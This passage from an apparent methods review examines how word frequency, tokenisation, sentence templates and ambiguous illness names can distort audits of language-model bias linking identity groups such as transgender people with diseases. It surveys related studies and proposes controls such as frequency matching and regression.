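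Part of the design limits this problem. The researchers repeated the test with the identity word as the blank, so that the model chose a group for a given illness. The illness name is then part of the context, so its frequency should not matter. If the two versions of the test count equally, a model with no real link between group and illness could score at most 75%, the average of 100% when it chooses the illness and 50% when it chooses the group. The mean for LGBTQ+ identities is slightly above 75%.

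The frequency of the identity words can distort this second half. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) found that words for advantaged groups are more frequent in an older benchmark, which would lower a score. The lists here may well have the opposite imbalance, because "gay" is much more common than "heteronormative" or "gender-typical", two of the terms for people who are not LGBTQ+. Xie and colleagues report only a combined score, so the size of either effect is unknown.

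Testing the majority group with the two lists swapped would also cancel out a preference for common names, because the preference would lower one group's score by as much as it raised the other's. It is unclear from the researchers' description whether they did this. Their worked examples are about gay and African American patients.

Their other test, a sentence version of the WEAT, gives some reason for suspicion. It compares two groups on two lists of illnesses, so a general preference for some names should largely cancel out. On this test the models no longer agree. Six of the 15 have a negative LGBTQ+ score, meaning that they associate LGBTQ+ words more with the *non-stereotypical* illnesses, and seven have a negative race score. BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, has the highest LGBTQ+ score on the preference test (88.74%) but scores −0.310 here. The disagreement does not prove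 that frequency explains the preference-test results, because cosines are an unreliable measure in models of this type. But a large, uniform bias on the preference test and mixed results on this one are roughly what we would expect if the preference test were picking up the priors.

A similar doubt applies to the biomedical models. By the study's figures, the four models trained on biomedical text average 84.4% on the LGBTQ+ preference test, against 75.3% for the other eleven. On race, the averages are 81.4% and 71.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that specialised training amplifies stereotypes, but it also changes which illness names are common in the training text. Medical journals discuss HIV, hypertension and obesity often, so a model trained on them could assign those names a higher probability for every patient.

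Another benchmark, *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), avoids the problem differently. It changes only the group named in a sentence, as in "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". According to *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023), it scores only the words that the two sentences share, so the frequency of those words largely cancels between the two.

*WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) kept the group fixed, as Xie and colleagues did, but first subtracted from each sentence's log-probability that of a matching sentence about a neutral group. The comparison between the stereotypical sentence and its counterpart is therefore a double difference. The paper tested six models for stereotypes about Ukrainian veterans and people displaced by war, and the scores fell on both sides of 50%. For displaced people in Ukrainian, Gemma-3-12B scored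 73.9% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1%, while most of the English scores were close to 50%. These results show that a test of this form need not put every model above 50%. However, the correction may not explain the contrast with the medical test, which used different groups, models and sentences. Another reservation is that fixed replacement rules produced the neutral sentences, and no person has reviewed them.

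### Where a model keeps word frequency

So far we have treated a word's frequency as a constant that appears in every context and cancels when it appears twice. Research on the internal workings of language models only partly supports this assumption.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the last step of BERT and GPT-2. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns the context into a list of numbers, h. In the final step, the prediction head adds a fixed list of numbers, b, and compares the sum with a stored list, e, for each word in the vocabulary. For a word w in a context c:

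log P(w | c) = h(c) · e(w) + b · e(w) − log Z(c)

Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. b · e(w) tends to be higher for more common words, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in the smallest GPT-2. Removing b made rare words more probable and common words less probable.

The formula makes the earlier algebra concrete. The term b · e(w) does not depend on the context, so it disappears when a probe compares two groups on the same illness. Log Z(c) does depend on the context, but for one-token names it is the same for every illness, so the double difference removes it. (With longer names, this holds exactly only for the first token.)

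The fixed term, b, matters much less in larger models. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how far the average prediction differed from the word frequencies of the training text. Removing b raised this gap from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in GPT-2 XL, the model behind the coronavirus result. With b included, GPT-2 XL follows word frequency as closely as the small model does, so it must encode most of the frequency information outside b.

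Some of the effect of word frequency may vary with the context. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies components that push a model's predictions towards or away from word frequencies. The less confident the model is, the closer its predictions are to those frequencies. If an unfamiliar identity word makes a model less confident, its predictions will move closer to them, and rare illness names will become less likely relative to common ones.

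That effect does not cancel. As a rough sketch, suppose that frequency adds λ × log f(i) to an illness's log-probability, where f(i) is the name's frequency and λ is how heavily the model relies on it in that context. The double difference between illnesses i and j then contains

(λ for "transgender" − λ for "a man") × [log f(i) − log f(j)]

If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the first name is a thousand times rarer than the second, the result is 0.1 × (−6.9) = −0.69. The rare illness would seem half as likely for transgender people, although the model had learned no link. Mixtral's low scores for "parasitic worm infections" could arise this way. A better comparison than diabetes would be an equally rare phrase of the same length, unrelated to parasites.

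When there are many names, a researcher can adjust for frequency statistically instead of matching the names in pairs. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 12 models associate abstract words with men more than they do concrete words. Its main analysis covers tens of thousands of words. The link persisted in 10 of the 12 models when word frequency was included as a variable, and it appeared in 11 when the analysis used only the rarest fifth of the words. The same approach would work on the audit's 110 illnesses, although each fifth would hold only 22 names.

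### Frequent words in reward models

After a chatbot has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further before release, using a reward model that has learned from people's choices between answers to score each answer's quality. Quality should not depend on how common a word is, so one might expect this stage to remove the effect of word frequency.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and repeated this with "best" and "worst". More frequent words received significantly higher scores in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst".

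Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. Once the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the counts became two for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The preference for frequent words is solid for "worst" and rather weak for "best".

Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect of word frequency comes from the underlying language model. A follow-up by several of the same researchers makes this plausible, though it did not test frequency. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that reward models built on Llama favour words about achievement and those built on Gemma favour words about relationships, even after identical training on the same preferences. The researchers traced the difference to the log-probabilities of the original models.

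A bias probe could also use reward scores, for instance by having a reward model rate "HIV" and "appendicitis" as one-word answers to a question about a gay patient. A higher score for "HIV" would be open to the same objection as Xie and colleagues' preference test. Asking the same question about a straight patient would help here too.

### "Coronavirus" before 2020

A word's frequency also depends on when the training text was written. The ten GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 models in the audit were trained on text that ends before 2020, in which "coronavirus" was a specialist term. The other six, from the Llama and Mistral families, were trained on text that runs to about 2023, by which time the word had become one of the best-known illness names in the world.

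The older models therefore cannot have learned anything about who catches COVID-19. If GPT-2 XL associates "coronavirus" with some group, the association comes from text about earlier outbreaks or from how a few articles happened to describe patients.

The date also affects how one should measure frequency. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) estimates frequency both from a general word list compiled from many sources and from a direct count in the model's own training text. The two estimates should roughly agree for most illness names. But a list that includes text from 2020 onwards would greatly overestimate how often "coronavirus" appears in GPT-2's training text, and a researcher who used it would match the word with common illnesses instead of rare ones. OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of that training text, would allow a direct count.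 No one outside Mistral AI can do this for the Mistral models, because the company has not disclosed their training data.

Rarity by itself cancels out in the audit's score, so it cannot explain why "coronavirus" came last in GPT-2 XL. It does make the estimate fragile, since a few dozen news items can shift the prediction for a word that is rare in the training data. The audit's results fit this account loosely. All the lists with "coronavirus" among the three lowest illnesses come from models trained before the pandemic, but most of these lists come from GPT-2 XL and share one reference phrase, so they are closer to one observation than to several. The T5 models also predate the pandemic but do not show this pattern.

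A rare word also has very small probabilities, and a logarithm magnifies changes in them. When Christian and colleagues compared two language models, the largest log differences often belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities. Applied to the invented figures for "coronavirus" (−9.0 and −10.5), this turns a gap of −1.5 into about −0.0001. A name with log-probabilities of −3.0 and −4.5 has the same gap but a weighted value of about −0.046, some 400 times as large. The weighting deliberately brings word frequency back in. The weighted value is a poor guide to whether a model has learned a link, but a reasonable one to whether a user would ever see the link's effect in the text the model writes.

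## Rare identity words and frequency effects on groups

Comparing two groups on the same illness cancels the frequency of the illness word, and a double difference also removes any shift common to all illnesses. But neither step makes up for a lack of text about one of the groups. "A man" appears in a huge number of training sentences, so a model can estimate fairly well what follows it. "Genderfluid" appears far less often, so the model's estimates are poorer, and neither subtraction removes errors that vary from illness to illness.

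Some identity words are far rarer than others. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) counted pronouns in English Wikipedia and found over 15 million occurrences of "he" but only about 4,500 of "xe", a pronoun that some non-binary people use. Most of those 4,500 referred to an organisation called Xe. Terms for racial and ethnic groups also differ in frequency. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that terms for white people were the most common in BERT's training text, followed by terms for Black people. Terms for Asian people were much less common, and Jewish terms barely appeared.

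### Predictions after a rarely seen word

A simple formula shows two ways in which an estimate for a rare word can go wrong. Let n be the number of places in the training text where an illness could follow the identity word g, and c the number of times illness i does follow. A cautious estimate mixes this evidence with the illness's overall share of the text, P(i):

estimated P(i | g) = [c + k × P(i)] / (n + k)

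The constant k sets how much weight the overall share gets. For "a man", n is so large that k hardly matters. Language models do not compute this formula, but the same trade-off applies to them.

If k is large compared with n, the estimate for a rare word falls back on the general pattern, P(i). The pull towards overall word frequencies that Kobayashi and colleagues found in the last step of GPT-2 is one way this could happen. The audit's score then becomes

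log P(i) − log P(i | "a man")

This expression is the corrected score of "a man" with the sign reversed. It doesn't depend on the identity word, so every rare word would rank the 110 illnesses in the same order. If writers mention mental illness less often than average after "a man", every rare word would seem linked to mental illness. The audit's main finding could therefore arise without the model having learned anything about transgender people.

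The general pattern could also come from similar sentences rather than from an average over all text. In "The person who is … has", a model might treat an unfamiliar adjective like better-known ones in the same position, such as "disabled" or "pregnant", many of which describe a state of health. This would also shift the illness scores by about the same amount for every unfamiliar adjective.

When an identity word is rare, the few texts that contain it determine the result. Suppose the training text has 500 usable mentions of "genderfluid" and each of the 110 illnesses follows such a word once in a thousand times on average (both figures are invented). The expected count for each illness is 0.5. By chance alone, about 67 of the illnesses would never follow the word, 33 would follow it once, and ten would follow it at least twice. Those ten would look at least four times as probable as they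 should, and they would be a different ten for "genderqueer".

A few sources can dominate even a common word. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that models associate some first names with particular people, so that "Trump" is a likely next word after "Donald". The text models generated after "Donald is a" differed substantially from what they generated for other names.

A link that the model has really learned about transgender and gender-diverse people would leave a third pattern:

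| Explanation | Do the five gender-diverse words give similar scores? | Do equally rare, unrelated adjectives give them too? |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback on general patterns | Yes | Yes |
| A few texts dominate | No | No |
| Learned link with the group | Yes | No |

In most of the models, the five words shift similarly towards mental illness, which counts against the few-texts explanation. Either of the other two explanations could account for this shift and for Mixtral's low scores for parasitic worm infections. Telling those two apart would require scores for equally rare, unrelated adjectives, which Hafner and colleagues did not collect.

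### Word vectors from shuffled text

The best evidence that frequency alone can create a bias score comes from word vectors. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) scored about 222,000 words in English Wikipedia. Each word's score was its average cosine similarity to eight female words ("she", "daughter" and so on) minus its average for eight male words. They built the vectors with two standard algorithms, GloVe and word2vec. The most frequent words leaned male with both algorithms, and rare words leaned female with GloVe.

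This pattern could have reflected how Wikipedia uses the words. To test that, the researchers moved every word to a random place in the text, which kept its frequency but destroyed its context, and averaged the scores over five such shuffles. A sound measure should find no gender bias in shuffled text, yet with both algorithms the male bias grew with a word's frequency, and the effect was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. A likely reason is that the vectors encode frequency as well as meaning, so frequent words end up nearer to "he", which appears 11.8 million times in this text, than to "she", which appears 3.5 million times.

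Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested this by changing the frequency of "he". They deleted random sentences containing the word until it appeared about a million times, then 100,000 and then 10,000, while "she" fell only from about 3.5 to 3.3 million. Because the deletions were random, the words that typically surround "he" stayed the same, so the bias of every other word should have stayed the same too. The researchers then scored 4,384 words that people had rated for how masculine or feminine they seemed.

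With GloVe, frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare words towards the rarer one. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". With FastText, all words eventually leaned female, while with word2vec the change affected only the most frequent words. Comparisons of "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor" showed similar distortions.

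Given these experiments, word frequency may explain some results for gender-diverse words. In GloVe vectors, Dev and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.81 between "doctor" and "man" and 0.79 between "doctor" and "woman", but only 0.04 between "doctor" and "nonbinary". The figures for "nurse" were 0.62, 0.75 and 0.13. Dev and colleagues conclude that stereotypes about occupations matter less for non-binary people. That may be true, but words of very different frequency tend to have a low cosine in GloVe, whatever they mean.

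The findings on co-occurrence are more encouraging for the audit. The study of gender bias metrics also tested a measure based on pointwise mutual information, which simply counts how often a word x appears near the female words A and the male words B:

bias(x) = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

This is the audit's score computed with counted probabilities instead of predicted ones. It showed no clear dependence on frequency in either the original or the shuffled text, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

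This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. The researchers varied the frequency of the scored words, not the group words, and the female list was only about three times rarer than the male one. The measure was also noisy for rare words. Valentini and colleagues use a smoothing constant of 0.01 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If an illness has an expected count of 0.5 but never appears near "genderfluid", adding 0.01 to its count gives a score of about −3.9 from chance alone. A neural model's predictions are smoother than raw counts, but the model learns them from the same few sentences.

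### Black names on Twitter

A frequency artefact can look like a social finding. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, trained word vectors on tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They ran the WEAT for each area, using Black and white first names and pleasant and unpleasant words, and compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation.

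| Correlation or regression coefficient of the anti-Black WEAT score with | No controls | Standard controls | Frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five relations were statistically significant, both without controls and after the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population and region. None was significant once they controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones. The negative signs were already a reason for doubt, since areas with more bias in their tweets had *less* racial resentment among white residents.

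Van Loon and colleagues call the measured bias "a complete methodological artifact". They argue that people use positive words more often than negative ones and that word vectors group words of similar frequency, so rare names end up closer to negative words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, and the test shows a bias against them.

That is a little too strong. The coefficient for segregation was −0.12 with both the standard controls and the name control, and it lost significance with the name control only because the uncertainty grew. Name frequency also closely tracks the Black share of the population, and real attitudes may vary with that share too. The study does show that the researchers learned little from the WEAT score that they could not have learned by counting names.

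The result also casts some doubt on the original name test by Caliskan and colleagues. Their finding held up with different names, but that is weaker support if the new Black names were also rarer than the white ones.

### Rare names in newer models

In BERT and GPT-2, a word's vector changes with the sentence, so the results for older vectors may not carry over. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) examined 3,757 first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, and counted how often the names appeared in the training text or the nearest available copy of it. In the copy for GPT-2, the median count was 13,593 for white men's names and 679 for Hispanic women's names.

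Among the names of racial minorities, rarer names were closer to unpleasant words in BERT, with a rank correlation of 0.492 between frequency and pleasantness. But with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, the correlation in BERT was −0.021. In GPT-2 it was close to zero with both lists, and in XLNet it was −0.139 with the longer list. The association between rare names and unpleasant words is therefore not a general property of such models, and the study found no sign of it in the model family that produced the coronavirus result.

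The researchers also put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and measured how much its vector changed from one sentence to the next. In all four models, the vectors of rare names changed less (with correlations between −0.52 and −0.76), which means the surrounding sentence had less influence on how the model represented a rare name.

There are two possible reasons, matching the two ways the estimate above could go wrong. The model might reuse the few contexts in which the name appeared in training, or it might fall back on a general default. Wolfe and Caliskan argued for the first, which their title calls "overfitting", because the vectors of rare names seemed to change more between the model's first layer and its later ones. But Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in that calculation and found no significant relation after correcting it. The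 study still shows that context shapes rare names less, but it no longer explains why.

Country names give some support to the default. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) found that BERT's vectors for rarely mentioned countries resembled each other more than those for frequently mentioned ones. Haiti's vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the vectors of 59 other countries, while France's did with only 21. When they hid a country's name in a Wikipedia sentence, BERT recovered 42% of the frequent names and 26% of the rare ones. It completed "The poorest country in the world is" with China, India or Brazil, which are frequently mentioned but are not the poorest. However, frequency explained only about 8% of the variation in how similar a country's vector was to the others.

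More recent models also rely on word frequency. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested large language models on judging whether one statement follows from another. They were more accurate when word frequencies pointed to the correct answer than when this cue was weak or misleading. Further training on such tasks made them more sensitive to this cue. The test did not involve identity words, but the results make it less likely that the problem disappeared after BERT.

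### Matching groups on frequency

The most direct remedy is to choose equally common names for the two groups. Sunsay and Rich (2023) did this in *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia*, whose subject is close to the audit's. The theory holds that people evolved to feel disgust at signs of infection, and that they mistake an unfamiliar appearance for such a sign. If the theory is right, old travel books should link foreign peoples with disgust.

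The study trained GloVe vectors on 466 travel books from 1795 to 1935, about 47 million tokens. It compared 13 names for native groups with 13 for non-native groups, which appeared 4,856 and 4,628 times on average, respectively. The native names were much closer to words of disgust than the non-native names were (an effect size of 1.66). Words for facial features showed no such link, which counts against the theory that fear of infection explains the association. The association seemed to come through words such as "savages", so contempt explains it better.

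The disgust words were much rarer than the pleasant words they were compared with, averaging 442 occurrences against 5,169. This imbalance matters less if the two sets of group names are equally frequent, because any general tendency for words of similar frequency to be associated then affects both sets equally and cancels out.

One weakness of the study is that it matched only the names' average frequency. One very common name and 12 rare ones can have the same average as 13 names of middling frequency, and GloVe would treat the two sets differently. The permutation test found no significant difference (p = 0.91), but with so few names it could easily miss one. Comparing the names in pairs, or at least comparing their average log frequency, would be safer. Even so, a difference in frequency does not obviously explain an effect of this size.

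Matching names by frequency also requires counts that reflect the model's training text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, paired 200 names that models process as single tokens with 200 that they split into pieces, such as "Emily" with "Emilee". The names in each pair belonged to the same racial and gender group and were similar in frequency, length and strength of association with that group. Inside three recent models, the two kinds of name still led to systematically different probabilities for words such as "excellent" and "worried". Splitting may be the cause, but the researchers point out that no one knows how often each name occurred in the models' training text. Two names that are equally common among Florida voters, the study's source of names, may not be equally common online.

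### Regression and equally rare words

With enough identity words, a researcher can adjust for frequency instead of matching it. For the audit, this would mean fitting an equation such as the following for each illness i:

score(g, i) = aᵢ + bᵢ × log f(g) + cᵢ × T(g) + error

Here f(g) is the identity word's frequency in the training text, and T(g) is 1 for transgender and gender-diverse words and 0 for others. The coefficient cᵢ is the part of the link that frequency does not account for. The equation uses log frequency because the effects tend to depend on ratios, so going from 100 mentions to 1,000 matters about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

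The audit's own identity words cannot support this analysis. The only two terms with T = 0, "a man" and "a woman", are very common, and the others are all much rarer, so the equation would fit about equally well whether the whole difference was attributed to frequency or to gender. To separate the two, the word list would need rare terms for people who are not transgender, and preferably more common terms for transgender people.

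Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a regression of this kind on first names, which are plentiful. They collected 300,000 answers by asking five small chat models which of two names better fitted sentences such as "___ is filling out taxes for 2025". The regression included each name's popularity among American babies along with race, gender and age.

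| Model | Coefficient for popularity | Coefficient for white names |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Popularity mattered more than race in three of the models, if the two variables are on similar scales. A preference for white names remained in Phi, Mistral and Qwen after adjustment for popularity, but not in Gemma or Llama. The popularity of a baby name is only a stand-in for its frequency in the training text. All the names came from lists of the 500 most popular, so the study provides little evidence about very rare ones.

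The most practical control for the audit is a set of equally rare words for people. "Ambidextrous", "teetotal" and "freckled" fit the same slot as "genderfluid" and, unlike "a man", have the same grammar. Counting them in the training text would show which are close enough in frequency. Suppose "coronavirus" has a score of −1.5 after "genderfluid". If most of the other adjectives give scores between −1.2 and −1.8, gender contributes little to the score. If they give scores around zero, rarity is a poor explanation. The control would need several dozen such words, because each has its own associations (a model may well connect "teetotal" with liver disease).

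A developer could also apply the sentence-deletion method of Valentini and colleagues to a small language model by training it twice, the second time after deleting most sentences that contain "a man". If "a man" then received illness scores like those of "genderfluid", rarity would be the cause. The same researchers suggest copying documents until both groups are equally frequent. That might remove the distortion in word vectors, but copying an article about one genderfluid person would not give the model information about any others.

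### Rarity as part of the harm

Several of these researchers would object to treating frequency as a nuisance. Dev and colleagues attribute the lack of text about non-binary people to a history of discrimination and erasure. Models trained on text with this gap either seldom write about non-binary people or misrepresent them, which adds to the imbalance in what people later read and write. In one of their tests, BERT read a sentence that referred to someone as "xir" and had to choose the pronoun in the next sentence. It never chose "xe", whereas it chose "he" correctly 86% of the time.

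Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument about countries. How often a country appears in BERT's training text correlates with the size of its economy at 0.82. BERT handles poor countries badly, which they attribute to word frequency but still call a harm. Wolfe and Caliskan regard frequency of representation as part of what makes up race and gender in a culture.

On this view, exclusion makes a word rare and its rarity distorts the model's predictions, so controlling for frequency would remove part of the effect that the researcher set out to measure. The objection is persuasive when the question is how a model treats people, because if a program overlooks a genderfluid patient's infection, it makes no difference to the patient whether a stereotype or a shortage of text was the cause.

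Valentini and colleagues reply that a difference in frequency is a bias in its own right, which researchers can measure by counting words, and that a measure of stereotyped contexts should not depend on it. This seems right if the question is what the model has learned about a group. The audit makes a claim about this, but a score does not support that claim if any equally rare adjective would produce the same score. Researchers can report the score with and without adjusting for frequency, since the unadjusted score is closer to what a user would encounter.

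The distinction also affects how a developer should fix the model. If the problem is a shortage of text, the remedy is to add more. Zhou and colleagues trained BERT further on 1,000 sentences about each of 20 countries, and its accuracy rose by 13% for those countries and fell by 3% for the rest. But more text does not help against a stereotype if the new text repeats it. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the more common a woman's name was, the more strongly BERT linked it with family instead of career. If a developer added thousands of articles that mention genderfluid people mainly in connection with mental illness, the word "genderfluid" would no longer be rare, but the model would have learned the stereotype.

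## Word splitting, sentence wording and double meanings

Two groups can be equally common in a model's training text and still get different association scores because of how the test is designed. The researcher chooses the sentence, the illness names and the method for combining several token probabilities into one number, and each choice can change the score even though the model stays the same.

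### One token or four

The audit adds up the log-probabilities of a name's tokens. Suppose a model has a single token for "cancer" but splits "dracunculiasis" into "dr", "ac", "uncul" and "iasis". With invented figures:

| | "Cancer" | "Dracunculiasis" |
|---|---|---|
| After "a man" | −6.0 | −9.0 − 4.0 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −15.0 |
| After "transgender" | −6.5 | −9.5 − 4.2 − 1.7 − 0.6 = −16.0 |
| Gap between groups, summed | −0.5 | −1.0 |
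| Gap, averaged per token | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Gap, corrected for the prior | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the model's log-probability for the name. It is usually lower for names with more tokens, which is not a problem when a probe compares two groups on the same name. But the gap between the groups is also a sum over tokens. Half of the gap for "dracunculiasis" arises after the first token, when the model is only completing a rare word. The gap can therefore vary more for long names, which may be one reason why "dracunculiasis" and "trichotillomania" appear so often at the bottom of the audit's lists.

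Averaging per token tends to overcorrect. In the example, it gives "dracunculiasis" (Guinea worm disease) a score of −3.75 after "a man" and "cancer" a score of −6.0, which makes dracunculiasis look more likely than cancer. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found the same problem in a grammar test that compared verb forms such as "admire", which is one token, and "admires", which is two. Except early in training, the two-token form always had the higher average, whether or not it was grammatical. This is probably because the second token of a word is easy to predict from the first, which raises the average.

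Averaging would shrink the gaps of long names towards zero and so change the ranking used in the audit's significance tests. Many of the mental illnesses have long names. If an identity word slightly lowers the probability of most names, summing moves the long ones down the ranking, or up if the word raises the probability. Running the tests with both methods would show whether the choice affects the results.

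Prior correction removes much of the effect of length on one group's score, as it does with rarity, but it leaves the gap between two groups unchanged. It therefore does nothing about drift in the later tokens. Researchers who test models on multiple-choice questions have not settled on one method either. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, prescribes prior correction for some question sets and no correction for others, such as yes/no questions, where both answers are single tokens. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes another option, dividing by the length of the text in bytes, so that the result does not depend on how a model splits words. Dividing by the number of tokens does make the result depend on this, as *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out. That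 would complicate an audit of five model families that split words differently.

Even the plain sum depends on how the text is split. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary by ranking candidate tokens and cutting the list off at an arbitrary point. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compared candidates just above the cut, which the model has as single tokens, with similar candidates just below it, which the model splits. In small models, having its own token made a piece of text up to 17 times as probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. This effect cancels between two groups if it is equally strong after both identity words, but the study averaged over contexts, so its results do not show whether it is.

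Different names for the same illness raise a related problem because they split its probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes this for multiple-choice answers. The audit's list contains both "hypertension" and "high blood pressure". Suppose a model gives "hypertension" a probability of 0.001 after "a man" and 0.003 after "transgender", and gives "high blood pressure" the reverse, because texts that use "transgender" tend to be more clinical. The two names would then score +1.10 and −1.10, even though the condition's total probability is the same for both groups. Adding the synonyms' probabilities before taking the logarithm would solve this.

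### Rewording the sentence

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates of earlier bias tests while keeping roughly the same meaning, and had a small group of experts vote on which versions to keep. One test checked whether a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative treats men and women differently. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the test's conclusion. Nine removed a significant gap, three produced a new one, and one reversed the gap's direction.

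The changes were larger in the fill-in-the-blank test of Kurita and colleagues, which already corrects for the prior. The figures show the share of character traits that the model linked more strongly with men:

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "___ is ___" | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "___ was ___" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "___ can be described as ___" | 6.09% | 2.74% |

Changing "is" to "was" turns a model that links most traits with women into one that links most with men. But positive and negative traits move together, and the difference between them never exceeds 4.5 percentage points. The wording seems mainly to change a general preference for male or female words, which remains after the prior correction here, as it did in Kurita and colleagues' results. A comparison of positive with negative traits would be much steadier, although the direction of the difference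 also varies. For the same reason, the audit's comparison of mental with physical illnesses should change less with rewording than its score for coronavirus alone.

Prompt format also affects bias scores. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 12 models the same 2,016 multiple-choice questions about gender in nine formats. The formats differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters. On a scale from −100 to 100, each model's highest and lowest bias scores differed by 12.7 to 34.1 points on questions that the accompanying text answered, and by 4.6 to 12.1 points on questions that it left open.

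Newer chatbots are steadier, but wording still affects some of their answers. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, showed eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 200 stereotyped statements and asked in five equivalent ways whether they agreed. In 17.1% of cases the answer changed at least once. Some of these changes are noise, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked again. When the chatbots were asked an identical question three times in a smaller sample, 6.3% of the answers changed, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings, so wording added about four percentage points. Each model's overall bias score still varied by 5 to 14 points between wordings. The models' ranking mostly held across wordings, but when Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four different kinds of task, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at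 least once.

*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) is a partial exception. It tested how two commercial models rate places, for example by the intelligence of their residents. Neither model was less biased under the original wording than under four alternatives. Rewording mainly changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. In one setting, its refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61% when the researchers reversed the rating scale. The audit avoids refusals by reading probabilities directly from models without chatbot training.

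### Grammar in the audit's template

The identity words do not fit the audit's single template equally well. "The person who is two-spirit has" is an ordinary construction, but English speakers write "the woman has" rather than "the person who is a woman has". The longer phrase probably occurs mostly in arguments about gender or in puzzles. The same goes for "the person who is a man", the phrase the audit compares all the others with. A model's predictions after that phrase may therefore be a poor measure of what the model associates with men.

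One remedy is to put every identity word into the same construction, as in "The transgender person has" and "The tall person has". "Cisgender" would match "transgender" in grammar, but it is rare and appears mainly in writing about gender identity, so it would introduce that subject.

The illness names also differ in how well they fit after "has". English speakers say "has anxiety" or "has diabetes", but they need an article for "a cold", "a stroke", "an ear infection" and "an aneurysm", which the audit's list omits. The list also shortens some diagnoses to fragments, such as "bipolar" and "borderline personality". These ill-fitting names should be improbable for every group, and the subtraction cancels that shared effect. But if a model rarely predicts "cold" as an illness in this position, most of the word's remaining probability comes from its other meanings.

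### Words with more than one meaning

After "The person who is a man has", the word "cold" could begin "cold hands" or "cold feet". A probe records the total:

P("cold") = P("cold" as an illness) + P("cold" in any other sense)

Suppose the illness sense of "cold" has a probability of 0.0001 after both "a man" and "transgender", while the other senses together have 0.0009 after "a man" and 0.0003 after "transgender". The association score is then log(0.0004 / 0.0010) = −0.92. This wrongly suggests that the model predicts colds less often for transgender people, when the probability of the illness sense is the same in both cases. Scoring "a cold" followed by a full stop would exclude most of the other meanings.

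"Stroke", "hives" and "aids" have the same weakness. The audit's list prints every name in lower case. If the models received "aids" in that form, the score for the disease also includes the ordinary word, as in "has aids for hearing". The name "hiv" has no second meaning, but it is much rarer than "HIV".

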